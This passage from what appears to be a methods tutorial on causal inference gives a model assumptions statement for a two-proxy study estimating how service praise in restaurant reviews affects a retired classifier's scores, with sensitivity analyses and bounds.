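Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. Following Ringlein and colleagues' advice, researchers running a two-proxy study should define the unlabeled concept, trace how each proxy could be linked to the treatment and the outcome, and ask whether the proxies are too simple for the concept they represent.

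### A model statement for the restaurant reviews

A statement for the running example could read as follows. It assumes that the company has retired the classifier, so the researchers have only its stored scores.

> We claim that praise for the service causes the classifier's score to rise by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.17) in the population from which we sampled 1,000 reviews. Without correction, the difference is 0.40. We could not test edited reviews because the classifier is no longer available. We use the two-proxy method to correct for praise for the food, which has no labels. The proxies are whether the diner attached a photo of a dish (Z) and whether the diner ticked a box to recommend one (W). We make five assumptions. First, no other unlabeled concept both affects the score and is associated with service praise. We can't verify this,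 but a non-zero estimate for generous tips, which the classifier never saw, would count against it. Second, among reviews with the same food and service praise, photos are unrelated to the score. The classifier did not process photos, but people who attach them may write differently. Third, among diners who say the same about the food, the tick box is unrelated to service praise and photos. This would be false if some diners use every feature of the site. Fourth, food praise is either present or absent, both proxies reflect it, and the proxies are associated with each other whether or not a review praises the service. Fifth, reviews with and without food praise each include some that praise the service and some that don't, which we can't check without food labels. The third assumption worries us most. If service praise itself made diners 5 percentage points more likely to tick the box, the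 effect would be 0.136. If a quarter of the covariance between photos and ticks came from diners' general habits, the effect would be zero. Bounds that don't use the photo run from 0.02 to 0.65, but they still require a valid tick box and a bridge function that is never negative.
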